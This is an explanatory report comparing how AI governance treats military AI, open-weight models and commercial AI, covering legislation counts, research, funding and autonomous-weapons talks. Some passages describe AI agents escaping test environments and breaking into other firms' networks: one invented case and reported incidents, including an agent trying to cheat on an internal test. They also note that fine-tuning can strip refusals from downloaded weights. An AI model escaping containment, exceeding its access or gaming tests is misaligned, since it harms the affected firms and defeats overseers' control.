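# Military, open-source and private-sector AI risks: how governance debates set priorities among them

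## What the three categories of AI risk are and where they overlap

AI governance is the effort to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, through laws, treaties, technical standards and companies' internal policies. The people who do this work have limited time, money and political support, and they disagree about which dangers to address first. They usually divide the dangers into three categories: military AI, meaning AI used by armed forces; open-weight models, which anyone can download; and commercial development and deployment, meaning the systems that companies build, test and sell.

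The three categories are convenient shorthand but a rather loose classification. A company can sell its model to an army or release it for anyone to download, including an army. Where the categories overlap depends on how modern AI models are built and distributed.

### Models, weights and access

Most of the overlap comes from general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with narrow AI, which does one job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A chess program has little military use, but a large language model that drafts business letters can also summarise intelligence reports.

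Such a model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. During pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, a developer feeds the network huge quantities of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The weights hold the result of this training, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

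Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on many X-ray images. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse harmful requests, but someone with access to the weights can use it to undo the refusals.

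Most people use AI models as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters that block some harmful requests and answers. An agent is a system that can also use tools, such as a browser or a computer's command line, to pursue a goal with little supervision. A system's filters are separate from the model's weights, so a person who downloads only the weights gets the model without the filters.

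A hosted model stays on servers run by its developer or a partner. Customers send it requests through an app or a programming interface, and the host can monitor those requests, limit customers' use or cut them off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that releases weights can no longer decide who gets access, monitor use or roll back the release. A company can therefore open a hosted model at any time, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

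Several arrangements fall between releasing a model's weights and keeping the model fully closed. Some companies, for example, let customers fine-tune a model through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. Open-weight and hosted models therefore differ in whether anyone can notice a harmful change and stop it, rather than in whether users can fine-tune them.

News reports and companies often call downloadable models "open source", which is usually wrong. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. It also requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. Meta's Llama models do not meet this definition, because Meta attaches restrictive licence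 conditions and does not release the training code. The weights matter most for misuse, because a stranger can run and alter the model with the weights alone. But the distinction still matters legally, because the EU's AI Act exempts many AI systems released under "free and open-source licences", and a downloadable model with a restrictive licence may not qualify.

### What each category covers

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, for anything from logistics to choosing and attacking targets. Public debate focuses on two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions, which a human approves or rejects. Military AI also includes everyday tools such as programs that plan convoy routes for supply officers, often adapted from civilian transport software.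 In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace*, a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) count even finance and recruitment software as military once armed forces use it, because an army cannot mobilise without such tools and an enemy may attack them.

Military AI has no agreed boundary. Some countries use their soldiers to guard borders, fight organised crime or deliver medicine to rural areas, while others confine them to war, so the same border camera is military equipment in one country and police equipment in another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) uses a much narrower definition for the systems it proposes to put under special oversight. Machine learning must be necessary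 to the system's function and bring risks of its own, and the system must contribute to decisions or advice about lethal force. The convoy program counts as military AI for Persi Paoli and colleagues but does not meet this narrower definition. Any claim about how large or how neglected "military AI" is depends heavily on which of the two definitions is used.

The category of open-weight models is easier to define, because a model's weights are either available for download or not. In a typical use, a clinic runs a downloaded model on its own computer to tidy up doctors' notes, so patient records never leave the building.

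Commercial development and deployment covers companies that build AI for commercial gain and businesses that use it. For example, one firm may build a shop's customer-service chatbot on a model that another firm hosts. Development includes training, testing and use inside the company, while deployment begins when customers or the public get the system. The EU's AI Act makes a related distinction between a "provider", who develops a system and brings it to market, and a "deployer", who uses it. The definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page include supply in the course of a commercial activity "whether in return for payment or free of ...", so a company that gives away its model weights to win users is still a commercial actor. Z.AI, the Chinese company whose staff wrote the open-weight framework with Tse's organisation, Concordia AI, is one such firm.

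The three categories are based on different criteria. "Military" refers to who uses a system, "open-weight" to how it is distributed, and "commercial" to who builds it and for what gain. A system can therefore belong to more than one category. It can also fall outside all three, as does a model that a university trains and keeps for its own experiments.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) handles this overlap sensibly. It groups 88 possible items of information about an incident into eight dimensions. The economic sector where the system was used and the rights to use the model fall under different dimensions, so whoever files a report can describe both. Debates about priorities make people choose between them, which is especially awkward with AI because the gap between its civilian and military applications is unusually small, as Simmons-Edler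 and colleagues point out. Their table of military systems includes Defense Llama, a command and targeting tool from the American company Scale AI.

### Category and hazard

A category also differs from a hazard, which here means the way harm comes about, such as a cyberattack, a strike on the wrong target, or an AI system that escapes human control. (Perset and colleagues instead use "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.) Bengio and colleagues sort risks by hazard into malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons; malfunctions, which include unreliable answers and loss of control; and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. They give military use no section of its own and discuss open-weight models in their chapter on managing risks, as a form of release that makes several of these hazards harder to contain.

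The same hazard can occur in every category. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) assumes that military systems will probably share the weaknesses of other AI systems. One such weakness is poor performance in conditions unlike those of the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. In a clinic, the same weakness might lead to bad advice about a patient with an unusual condition. The technical fault is much the same in both cases, but the stakes, the people who could intervene and the applicable law differ.

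This matters when ranking the categories. Someone who calls open-weight models more dangerous than military AI may be comparing a terrorist with a pathogen to a misidentified lorry, so the ranking may reflect the difference between those hazards as much as the difference between the categories. A fairer comparison would use the same hazard throughout and examine how the user, the form of release or the builder affects it.

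### Three invented cases

Three cases show how the categories apply. In the first, an army buys access to a company's hosted model, and staff officers use it to summarise intelligence reports. In the second, a criminal downloads a company's open-weight model, fine-tunes it to find flaws in software and breaks into a firm's network. In the third, a company is testing an unreleased agent's hacking skills in a closed environment when the agent escapes onto the internet and breaks into another firm's computers.

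| Case | Who uses it | How it is distributed | Who builds it, and for what gain | Hazard | Possible counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army buys access | Armed forces | Hosted | A company, for fees | Unreliable summary leads to a bad decision | Military, commercial |
| Criminal fine-tunes a download | A private criminal | Open-weight | A company, to win users; then the criminal, for loot | Cyberattack | Open-weight; commercial if the count goes back to the company |
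| Agent breaks out of a test | The company itself | Not released | The company, for future sales | Cyberattack that nobody ordered | Commercial, if the count includes development |

The army's purchase belongs on two lists, and real contracts of this kind have led to public disputes, but it can also be left off both. The AI Act, in the consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, does not apply to systems in so far as they are used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* of the Act adds that the exclusion holds for public and private bodies alike, so it applies even when the seller is a company. The Act still covers the same model when a bank uses it. On the military side, Persi Paoli and colleagues note that multilateral talks dealt until recently only with lethal autonomous weapons, and a tool that summarises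 reports is not a weapon. A civilian regulator and a weapons negotiator could each reasonably regard the officers' software as someone else's responsibility.

The criminal's break-in is an open-weight case, and it is also a commercial case if we trace it back to the company that trained the model. If investigators find that the criminal works for an army's cyber unit, this single intrusion belongs to all three categories. That is plausible, since Bengio and colleagues report that both criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. But the break-in could just as easily fall into none of the categories. A developer cannot observe what people do with released weights, as Tse and colleagues stress, and if the police never learn that a model helped, the break-in enters the statistics as ordinary computer crime.

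For the victim, the escaped agent has done exactly what the criminal did, but the case belongs in a different category because there was no release, no customer and no soldier. A count of harm from products on the market would therefore miss it. How the AI Act applies is also unclear. The Act excludes testing before a system reaches the market but keeps "testing in real world conditions" within its scope, which it defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside any laboratory or simulation. An agent that leaves a simulation without permission fits neither description well.

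Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI's broader review found more AI agent escape incidents* reported that an OpenAI agent had spent days inside the network of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, trying to cheat on an internal test. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The EU could open formal investigations as early as December 2026, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

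Totals for the three categories can't simply be added together, because some events fall under several categories and others under none. A count needs a stated rule for the first group and some allowance for the second. The argument about priorities comes down to three questions. The first is how much attention each category gets from lawmakers, researchers, funders and the press. The second is how much harm each does now and how much it could do. The third is whether attention should be proportional to the harm or go where additional effort would prevent the most harm.

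## How attention is measured and how it is divided

People who call a risk neglected rarely say what kind of attention they think it lacks. Attention can be measured by mentions in lawmakers' documents, binding duties, research papers, philanthropic funding or press coverage, and a risk can rank high on one measure and low on another. Lawmakers may, for example, mention a risk in dozens of documents without imposing any binding duty. Most of the available counts come from studies of other questions and do not separate military AI, open-weight models and commercial AI, so that division often has to be inferred.

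### What the US Congress has enacted

The most detailed count of legislation covers the US Congress. It comes from *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, a two-part analysis by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a research project at Georgetown University. AGORA (AI Governance and Regulatory Archive) is a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar texts about AI. A "document" in AGORA is either a whole law or one AI-focused part of a longer law, such as a section.

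Congress enacted 147 such documents between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 (about 76%) came from National Defense Authorization Acts, the annual laws that authorise US defence spending. The most common area of application was "military and public safety", which includes intelligence, weaponry and disaster response.

The 76% depends on counting sections. Congress passes one defence authorization act a year, so the 111 documents come from five laws, while the other 36 come from 19. If whole laws are counted instead, defence acts make up only about a fifth of the total. Counting sections is probably fairer, because a defence act can run to more than 3,000 pages and hold as much AI policy as a dozen smaller laws. But a section of a defence act is not always about defence. Members of Congress treat the act as a bill that must pass, and it includes much besides defence. For example,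 the act for fiscal 2026 authorises a programme to encourage the use of data and AI at American diplomatic posts.

The documents' requirements matter more than their origins. In the second part of its analysis, the Emerging Technology Observatory sorted the 147 documents by governance strategy. Most commission studies, assess the effects of AI systems, support research or training, bring interested parties together or call for further policy documents. Very few set performance requirements, launch pilot projects or create new institutions. One section of the fiscal 2024 act orders a pilot project that uses AI to manage fuel and aerial refuelling. A section of the fiscal 2023 act requires the Director of National Intelligence to draft a policy promoting AI tools that need no programming. Another, from the fiscal 2021 act, allows grants for teaching AI, among other subjects, to students in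 the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps. All three add to the number of AI provisions in defence law, but none limits what armed forces may do with AI.

More of the documents offer support, convene people or build institutions than deal with risks or harms. Even a "safety" tag is weak evidence of restraint, because some sections with that tag are meant to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously where GPS is unavailable. Such a requirement may well prevent accidents, but it also makes autonomous systems usable in more places.

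The pattern continued in the fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory found 37 AI-related sections in it and summarised eight. Several build capacity through research institutes for defence AI, shared environments for testing and training models, rules for storing biological data so that AI can use it, and a working group to strengthen the supply of small drones. One sets up a steering committee on advanced AI, including systems close to human-level generality, and makes it responsible for reducing risks as well as for adoption. The committee's duties end on December 31, 2027. The most direct prohibition requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek and High Flyer from its systems within 30 days. This restricts who may supply the Pentagon's AI, but not how the armed forces use AI from other suppliers. The Observatory's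 editors chose the eight sections by hand, so they are not a reliable guide to the other 29.

The act does contain some restraints. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, reviewed the bill shortly before it passed. He singles out section 1061, which concerns the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development begins, but the Pentagon can waive this requirement. Under section 1061 it must now tell the congressional defence committees about each waiver, including the weapon concerned, the reason and the expected duration, but the section does not limit waivers. Section 1654 reserves decisions to launch missile-defence interceptors for federal employees and the armed forces. Toh reads it as a response to companies that wanted to sell missile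 defence by subscription, so its main target is outsourcing. Other sections require intelligence agencies to track whether their AI is safe, lawful and effective, a framework Toh calls "threadbare" compared with the guidance the White House issued in 2024.

Congress therefore passes a great deal of legislation on military AI but restrains it rather little. A count of enacted laws leaves out rules such as the Pentagon's directive, which may be where the real restraint lies. But the Pentagon can waive its own directive, so the directive is a weaker limit than a statute, and in 2025 Congress asked only to be told about the waivers.

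### About a thousand governance documents

A second project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), used AGORA to look beyond enacted law. It used a language model to classify more than 950 AGORA documents by the risks they address and the economic sectors they cover. The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on the same six documents, according to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The risk categories come from a taxonomy by the MIT half of the team, which maintains the AI Risk Repository, a public database of AI risks.

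By April 2026 the team had extended the work to more than 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The results, which appear in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, differ only slightly from the pilot's.

| | Pilot, October 2025 | Update, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most-covered risks | Governance failure; security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them; lack of transparency | Security flaws and attacks; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency |
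| Least-covered risks | AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI systems interacting; devaluation of human effort | The same three, plus centralisation of power and environmental harm |
| Most-covered sectors | Public administration; scientific research; national security | Public administration; scientific research; information; national security |
| Least-covered sectors | Accommodation and food; arts and entertainment; real estate | Accommodation and food; management and support services; real estate |

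National security ranks near the top in both projects, but both draw on the same collection, AGORA, so the second result is not independent confirmation of the finding about Congress. AGORA splits each defence act into many documents, and the 111 from the earlier count would alone make up about 12% of the pilot's 950. A collection that stored each act as one document would probably rank national security lower.

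The mapping has other weaknesses, which its makers acknowledge. Most of the documents are American and federal, and many are only proposals. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk whenever the text contains governance-like language. The model also misapplied the "governance failure" category, so that category's high rank means nothing. Six documents are also a weak basis for choosing a classifier for 950, and the Initiative was still conducting a systematic validation study when the update appeared. The broad ordering is probably right, but small differences in rank are not worth interpreting.

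The sectors also match the three categories unevenly. "National security" is a reasonable proxy for military AI, though it includes intelligence agencies. Commercial AI has no sector of its own and is spread across nearly all the others. The MIT AI Risk Initiative observes that consumer-facing and labour-intensive sectors get comparatively little coverage, even though AI's social and economic effects are more immediate there. These sectors include uses such as a hotel's AI booking agent or a landlord's tenant-screening tool.

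The evidence is thinner still for open-weight models. The team checked each document for ten technical terms that describe the kind of AI it addresses. Most documents refer to "AI systems" or "AI models" in general, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that this may leave gaps for open-source AI. General wording covers open-weight models in principle, but a rule written for all AI systems may assume that the provider can monitor use or withdraw the product, which is impossible once the weights are public. Some provisions also affect open-weight models without being aimed at them. The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek's AI is an example, because DeepSeek releases the weights of its models but the reason for the ban is the company's nationality. It would be hard to distinguish such a provision from a real policy on open weights with a keyword search.

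### Twenty jurisdictions, with defence left out

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) avoided the American bias in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* by examining the European Union and 19 countries and territories, including Brazil, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty hosts a developer of the most capable models, but all have some influence over how companies sell and use them. The team read the original legal texts and recorded individual provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. If they finished searching a jurisdiction's texts and found nothing in an area, they recorded a confirmed absence.

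The mapping leaves out defence and national security entirely. AI laws often exempt military uses, which governments then regulate through separate instruments that they may never publish. A researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether a secret one exists, so any count of defence provisions would be incomplete in a way that nobody could correct. The omission is therefore not evidence that military AI is unregulated.

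Comparisons between countries are doubtful for the same reason. The United States may seem to pay unusual attention to military AI partly because Congress writes so many defence provisions into public law. A government that strictly controlled its army's AI through classified orders would score zero.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on civilian AI in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of all the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions target uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. In commercial AI, a business using a chatbot is therefore more likely to face a rule than the company that trained the underlying model. Rules about use also apply to criminals who download open-weight models, but they can be enforced only after someone notices the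 misuse.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a forum post, reports a similar gap on a smaller scale. It scores 21 laws, frameworks and company policies on how well they deal with each of 29 risks. A score of 1 means that the text mentions the risk, and 3 means that it has both provisions and means of enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for a mention. One person's scores are weak evidence, but they agree with what Schwab and colleagues found by a stricter method. The post also reports that companies' voluntary policies had the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models.

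Neither study breaks down binding duties by the three categories. The EU's AI Act gives a rough ordering for the jurisdiction with the strongest duties on developers. It binds companies that sell hosted models, exempts open-source releases from some duties, and does not apply to purely military use.

### Research papers

Conference papers offer the best count of research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Papers on AI safety, meaning work to protect highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and similar dangers, rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, nearly quadrupled over the same period, from 318 to 1,213,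 but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences grew so fast.

Silva wanted to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers in the study names Black communities. The study's categories suit that question, but none is for military AI or open-weight models. A paper on errors in a targeting system might fall under reliability or under general machine learning, where it would be hard to find among tens of thousands of others. The ten conferences also miss much of the work on military AI, since lawyers and security scholars publish mainly in journals. We therefore can't tell from the study whether researchers neglect military AI, although searching only these conferences could easily give that impression.

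Silva's figures reveal more about commercial AI. Almost 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements such as benchmark scores, while 0.8% draw on evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. Among ethics papers, 4.8% use evidence from deployed systems. Safety research does not concentrate on the disasters that people usually invoke to justify it. A total of 28 papers in six years cover control of AI systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. The figures include only conference papers, so they miss much of what companies and specialist institutes publish on their own websites.

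*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It includes research posted on the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues classed 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, then searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with these topics. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release.

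The two studies measure different things, since Silva's 0.8% concerns the evidence a paper uses and the 4% and 6% concern its topic. Both nevertheless show that researchers pay close attention to companies' models before release and very little to what the products do afterwards. Strauss and colleagues attribute this to the companies' incentives and their control of the data. The firm that runs a chatbot owns the logs of how customers use it, and publishing bad news about its own product seldom helps its business. That explanation seems plausible, but a firm may study its deployed systems closely and publish nothing, in which case a count of papers understates its attention.

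Attention to open-weight models is the hardest to measure, because none of these counts treats them as a separate category and the best available evidence is expert judgement. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes research on safety tools made specifically for such models as limited and lists 16 unsolved technical problems. These include how to test a model on the assumption that someone will tamper with it, and whether filtering dangerous material out of the training data works equally well for every kind of harm. Filtering greatly reduced knowledge of biological risks in some experiments but was ineffective in one attempt with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Comparisons are difficult because developers often do not report how much data they filtered.

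A simple keyword count would probably overstate how much research there is on the risks of open-weight models. Researchers use these models in experiments because anyone can inspect and alter them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 model allowed outside scientists to do safety research on a system near the frontier, and Silva's own classifiers were open-weight models. A search for "open-weight" would therefore return many papers that only use such a model, and someone would have to read the abstracts to separate them from papers that study open-weight models.

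### Money and news

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is growing very fast. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes it as on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

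These totals are not split by category. Technical safety research mostly concerns general-purpose models, which companies build, so much of the money probably bears on commercial development. But the same grant may also pay for experiments on an open-weight model, and an army may later use the results. Dividing the money would mean going through the grants one by one. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* does something like this for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller philanthropic funder. It assigns each of 89 organisations that the fund recommended for grants to a cause, based on the organisations' websites. It treats AI, which received about 86% of the money, as a single cause.

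Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds the field, warns that adding funders' totals together may count some money twice, because one funder gives to another that then makes its own grants. Many of its figures are also best guesses from public information.

Interpreting government spending takes even more care, because most military money for AI pays for the technology itself. For example, the fiscal 2026 defence act lets the Army start a small-drone programme called SkyFoundry, whose budget would indicate attention to military AI but hardly to its risks. The same is true of the far larger sums that investors put into AI companies. A fair comparison would include only money for finding, preventing or limiting harm, which public budgets seldom list separately. Testing a drone's targeting software, for instance, makes it both safer and more effective, so the cost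 could be classed as either safety or development.

None of the studies of documents, papers or grants includes news coverage, so it would have to be counted separately. Incident databases are a rough proxy, because they rely heavily on press reports. Schwab and colleagues cite 362 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The rise could mean that AI did more harm, that journalists took more interest, or both. The databases also overrepresent harm that reporters can see. A chatbot's bad advice to a teenager may reach a court and then a newspaper, while a targeting error in a military operation may stay secret, and a cyberattack that used a downloaded model may look like any other. Counting articles directly would also be difficult, because the press uses "open source" loosely.

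### How the choice of measure changes the answer

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether military AI is neglected, because some count how often governance texts mention it and others count the limits placed on it. Those who count mentions can cite the 76% of congressional AI texts that come from defence acts, and the high rank of national security among about 1,000 governance documents. Those who count limits can reply that the congressional texts mostly commission studies or support adoption, and that the EU's binding law does not apply to purely military AI.

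Commercial AI's ranking also depends on the measure. It looks well covered if the measure is binding rules on general-purpose models, or papers that test such models before release. It looks neglected if the measure is research on products in use. Even a large number of papers on the inner workings of language models would do little to reassure someone worried about discriminatory tenant screening. Open-weight models rank near the bottom on almost any count, but partly because hardly anyone treats them as a separate category. Casper and colleagues judge that specific safeguards are under-researched, which is better evidence of neglect than the models' absence from the tables.

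Some of these measures are better than others. Binding duties are the most informative test of whether policymakers neglect a risk, because a document can mention a danger, or even promote the technology that causes it, without reducing it. For claims about research, a paper's topic matters more than the model it uses. By these standards, the case that military AI lacks restraint is fairly strong in the United States and much harder to judge elsewhere, because so many of the rules may be secret. The case that researchers overlook commercial products after release is also strong, at least for published work. None of this shows which category deserves more effort, because neglect depends on effort relative to the size of the problem, and a small problem may need little.

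## Why most AI rules leave out military use

Few AI rules restrain armed forces, partly because the governments that wrote the main civilian rules excluded military use. Older treaties left them little choice in some cases, but in others they excluded it voluntarily. These governments discuss military AI elsewhere, mostly in forums that cannot make binding rules or where a single country can block a decision.

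### What the exclusions cover

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems that are "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a product that is also sold to civilians stays within the Act. The mention of "national security" extends the exclusion to intelligence agencies as well as armies. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military purposes, and the member states' governments pressed for the longer list. Under the same article, a European army can also use the output of a system that nobody sells in the EU without bringing that system under the Act, provided the use is purely military.

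The EU had little choice but to leave military use out of the AI Act, since the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Recital 24 of the Act relies on that clause, but also makes the more substantive argument that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." This wording nearly matches a clause in the organisation's founding statute of 1949, so the exclusion long predates concerns about AI. The exemption for national security is less absolute. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national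 security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law.

The United Nations has no such constitutional limit, and its General Assembly has a disarmament committee that votes on weapons every autumn. Yet when the Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance in August 2025, it kept both "limited to the non-military domain", a phrase from the preamble of its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, and neither body can regulate anything, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The Dialogue's topics include safe and trustworthy AI systems and the development of open AI models, so its agenda covers commercial and open-weight AI but not military AI.

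The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by the panel's 40 members, applies the limit strictly. It leaves out military applications, lethal autonomous weapons and the military misuse of chemical and biological technology. It does cover misuse by non-state groups, though the panel says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions in that area. The panel can therefore study whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help a military laboratory do so, although much of the evidence would be the same. The General Assembly can change these terms in 2027, when it reviews the wider UN agreement on digital technology that led to the panel.

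The Bletchley summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023, did not explicitly exclude military use, but its scope had a similar effect. The government confined the meeting to the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the first of its four topics was misuse, mainly by non-state actors. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this focus with the American debate about cybersecurity, in which the Chinese state is a major concern. Britain had made a point of inviting China, and a discussion of how governments use AI against each other could easily have become a quarrel.

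The *International AI Safety Report* came out of that summit and inherited much of its scope. Bengio and colleagues confine the 2026 edition to general-purpose AI and to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of its capabilities. This scope includes state-linked attackers, who appear in the report's account of cyberattacks, but excludes a specialised program that recognises tanks, because that is not general-purpose AI. The previous edition was broader and also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues intend the 2026 edition to complement work on such broader concerns, including the UN panel's. This division of labour makes sense for privacy but leaves a gap for military AI, which the UN panel is not allowed to study either. The gap is not due to the two groups being unaware of each other, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety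 Report and co-chairs the panel.

### Where governments discuss military AI

Armed forces must still obey international humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, which applies to weapons with AI as it does to any others. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. The law has no rules specific to AI, and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether to add some.

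They have done most of the arguing under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The convention works through protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. A protocol on autonomous weapons would be added to these. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and the member states then set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

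These talks cover only part of military AI, as well as some weapons that contain no AI. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) provisionally defines lethal autonomous weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics of a similar American definition object that it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The draft does not cover decision-support systems, even if the officers who use them rarely disagree with their output.

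The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), started by the Netherlands and South Korea, do discuss decision-support systems. They took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Their commitments are voluntary, and support for them has shrunk. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed the "blueprint for action" in Seoul. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

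A political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 has a similarly wide scope. More than 50 states have endorsed it, committing to define each military AI system's purpose, test the system throughout its life, and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, so a state that ignores it risks only damage to its reputation.

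The General Assembly is the one forum where reluctant powers cannot block a decision, because it decides by vote. In December 2024 it arranged consultations in New York on autonomous weapons (resolution 79/62) and asked governments for their views on military AI in general (resolution 79/239). In October 2026, its disarmament committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to an International Committee of the Red Cross count reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Such resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding.

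### The review conference of November 2026

States in the weapons convention hold a review conference every five years. The seventh opened in Geneva on November 16, 2026, and campaigners had treated it as a deadline. The UN Secretary-General and the ICRC president had jointly urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and several delegates repeated that call during UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

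The preparations had gone fairly well. The expert group's mandate, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so governments could work on the content of a possible treaty without agreeing to have one. During a session in March, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, according to its chair's remarks in the UN transcript of a preparatory meeting.

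Several groups asked the conference to open negotiations on a binding instrument. In August the ICRC (2026) sought a mandate to negotiate one in 2027. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots called for a protocol within a year that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed starting negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Halfway through the week, the campaign counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

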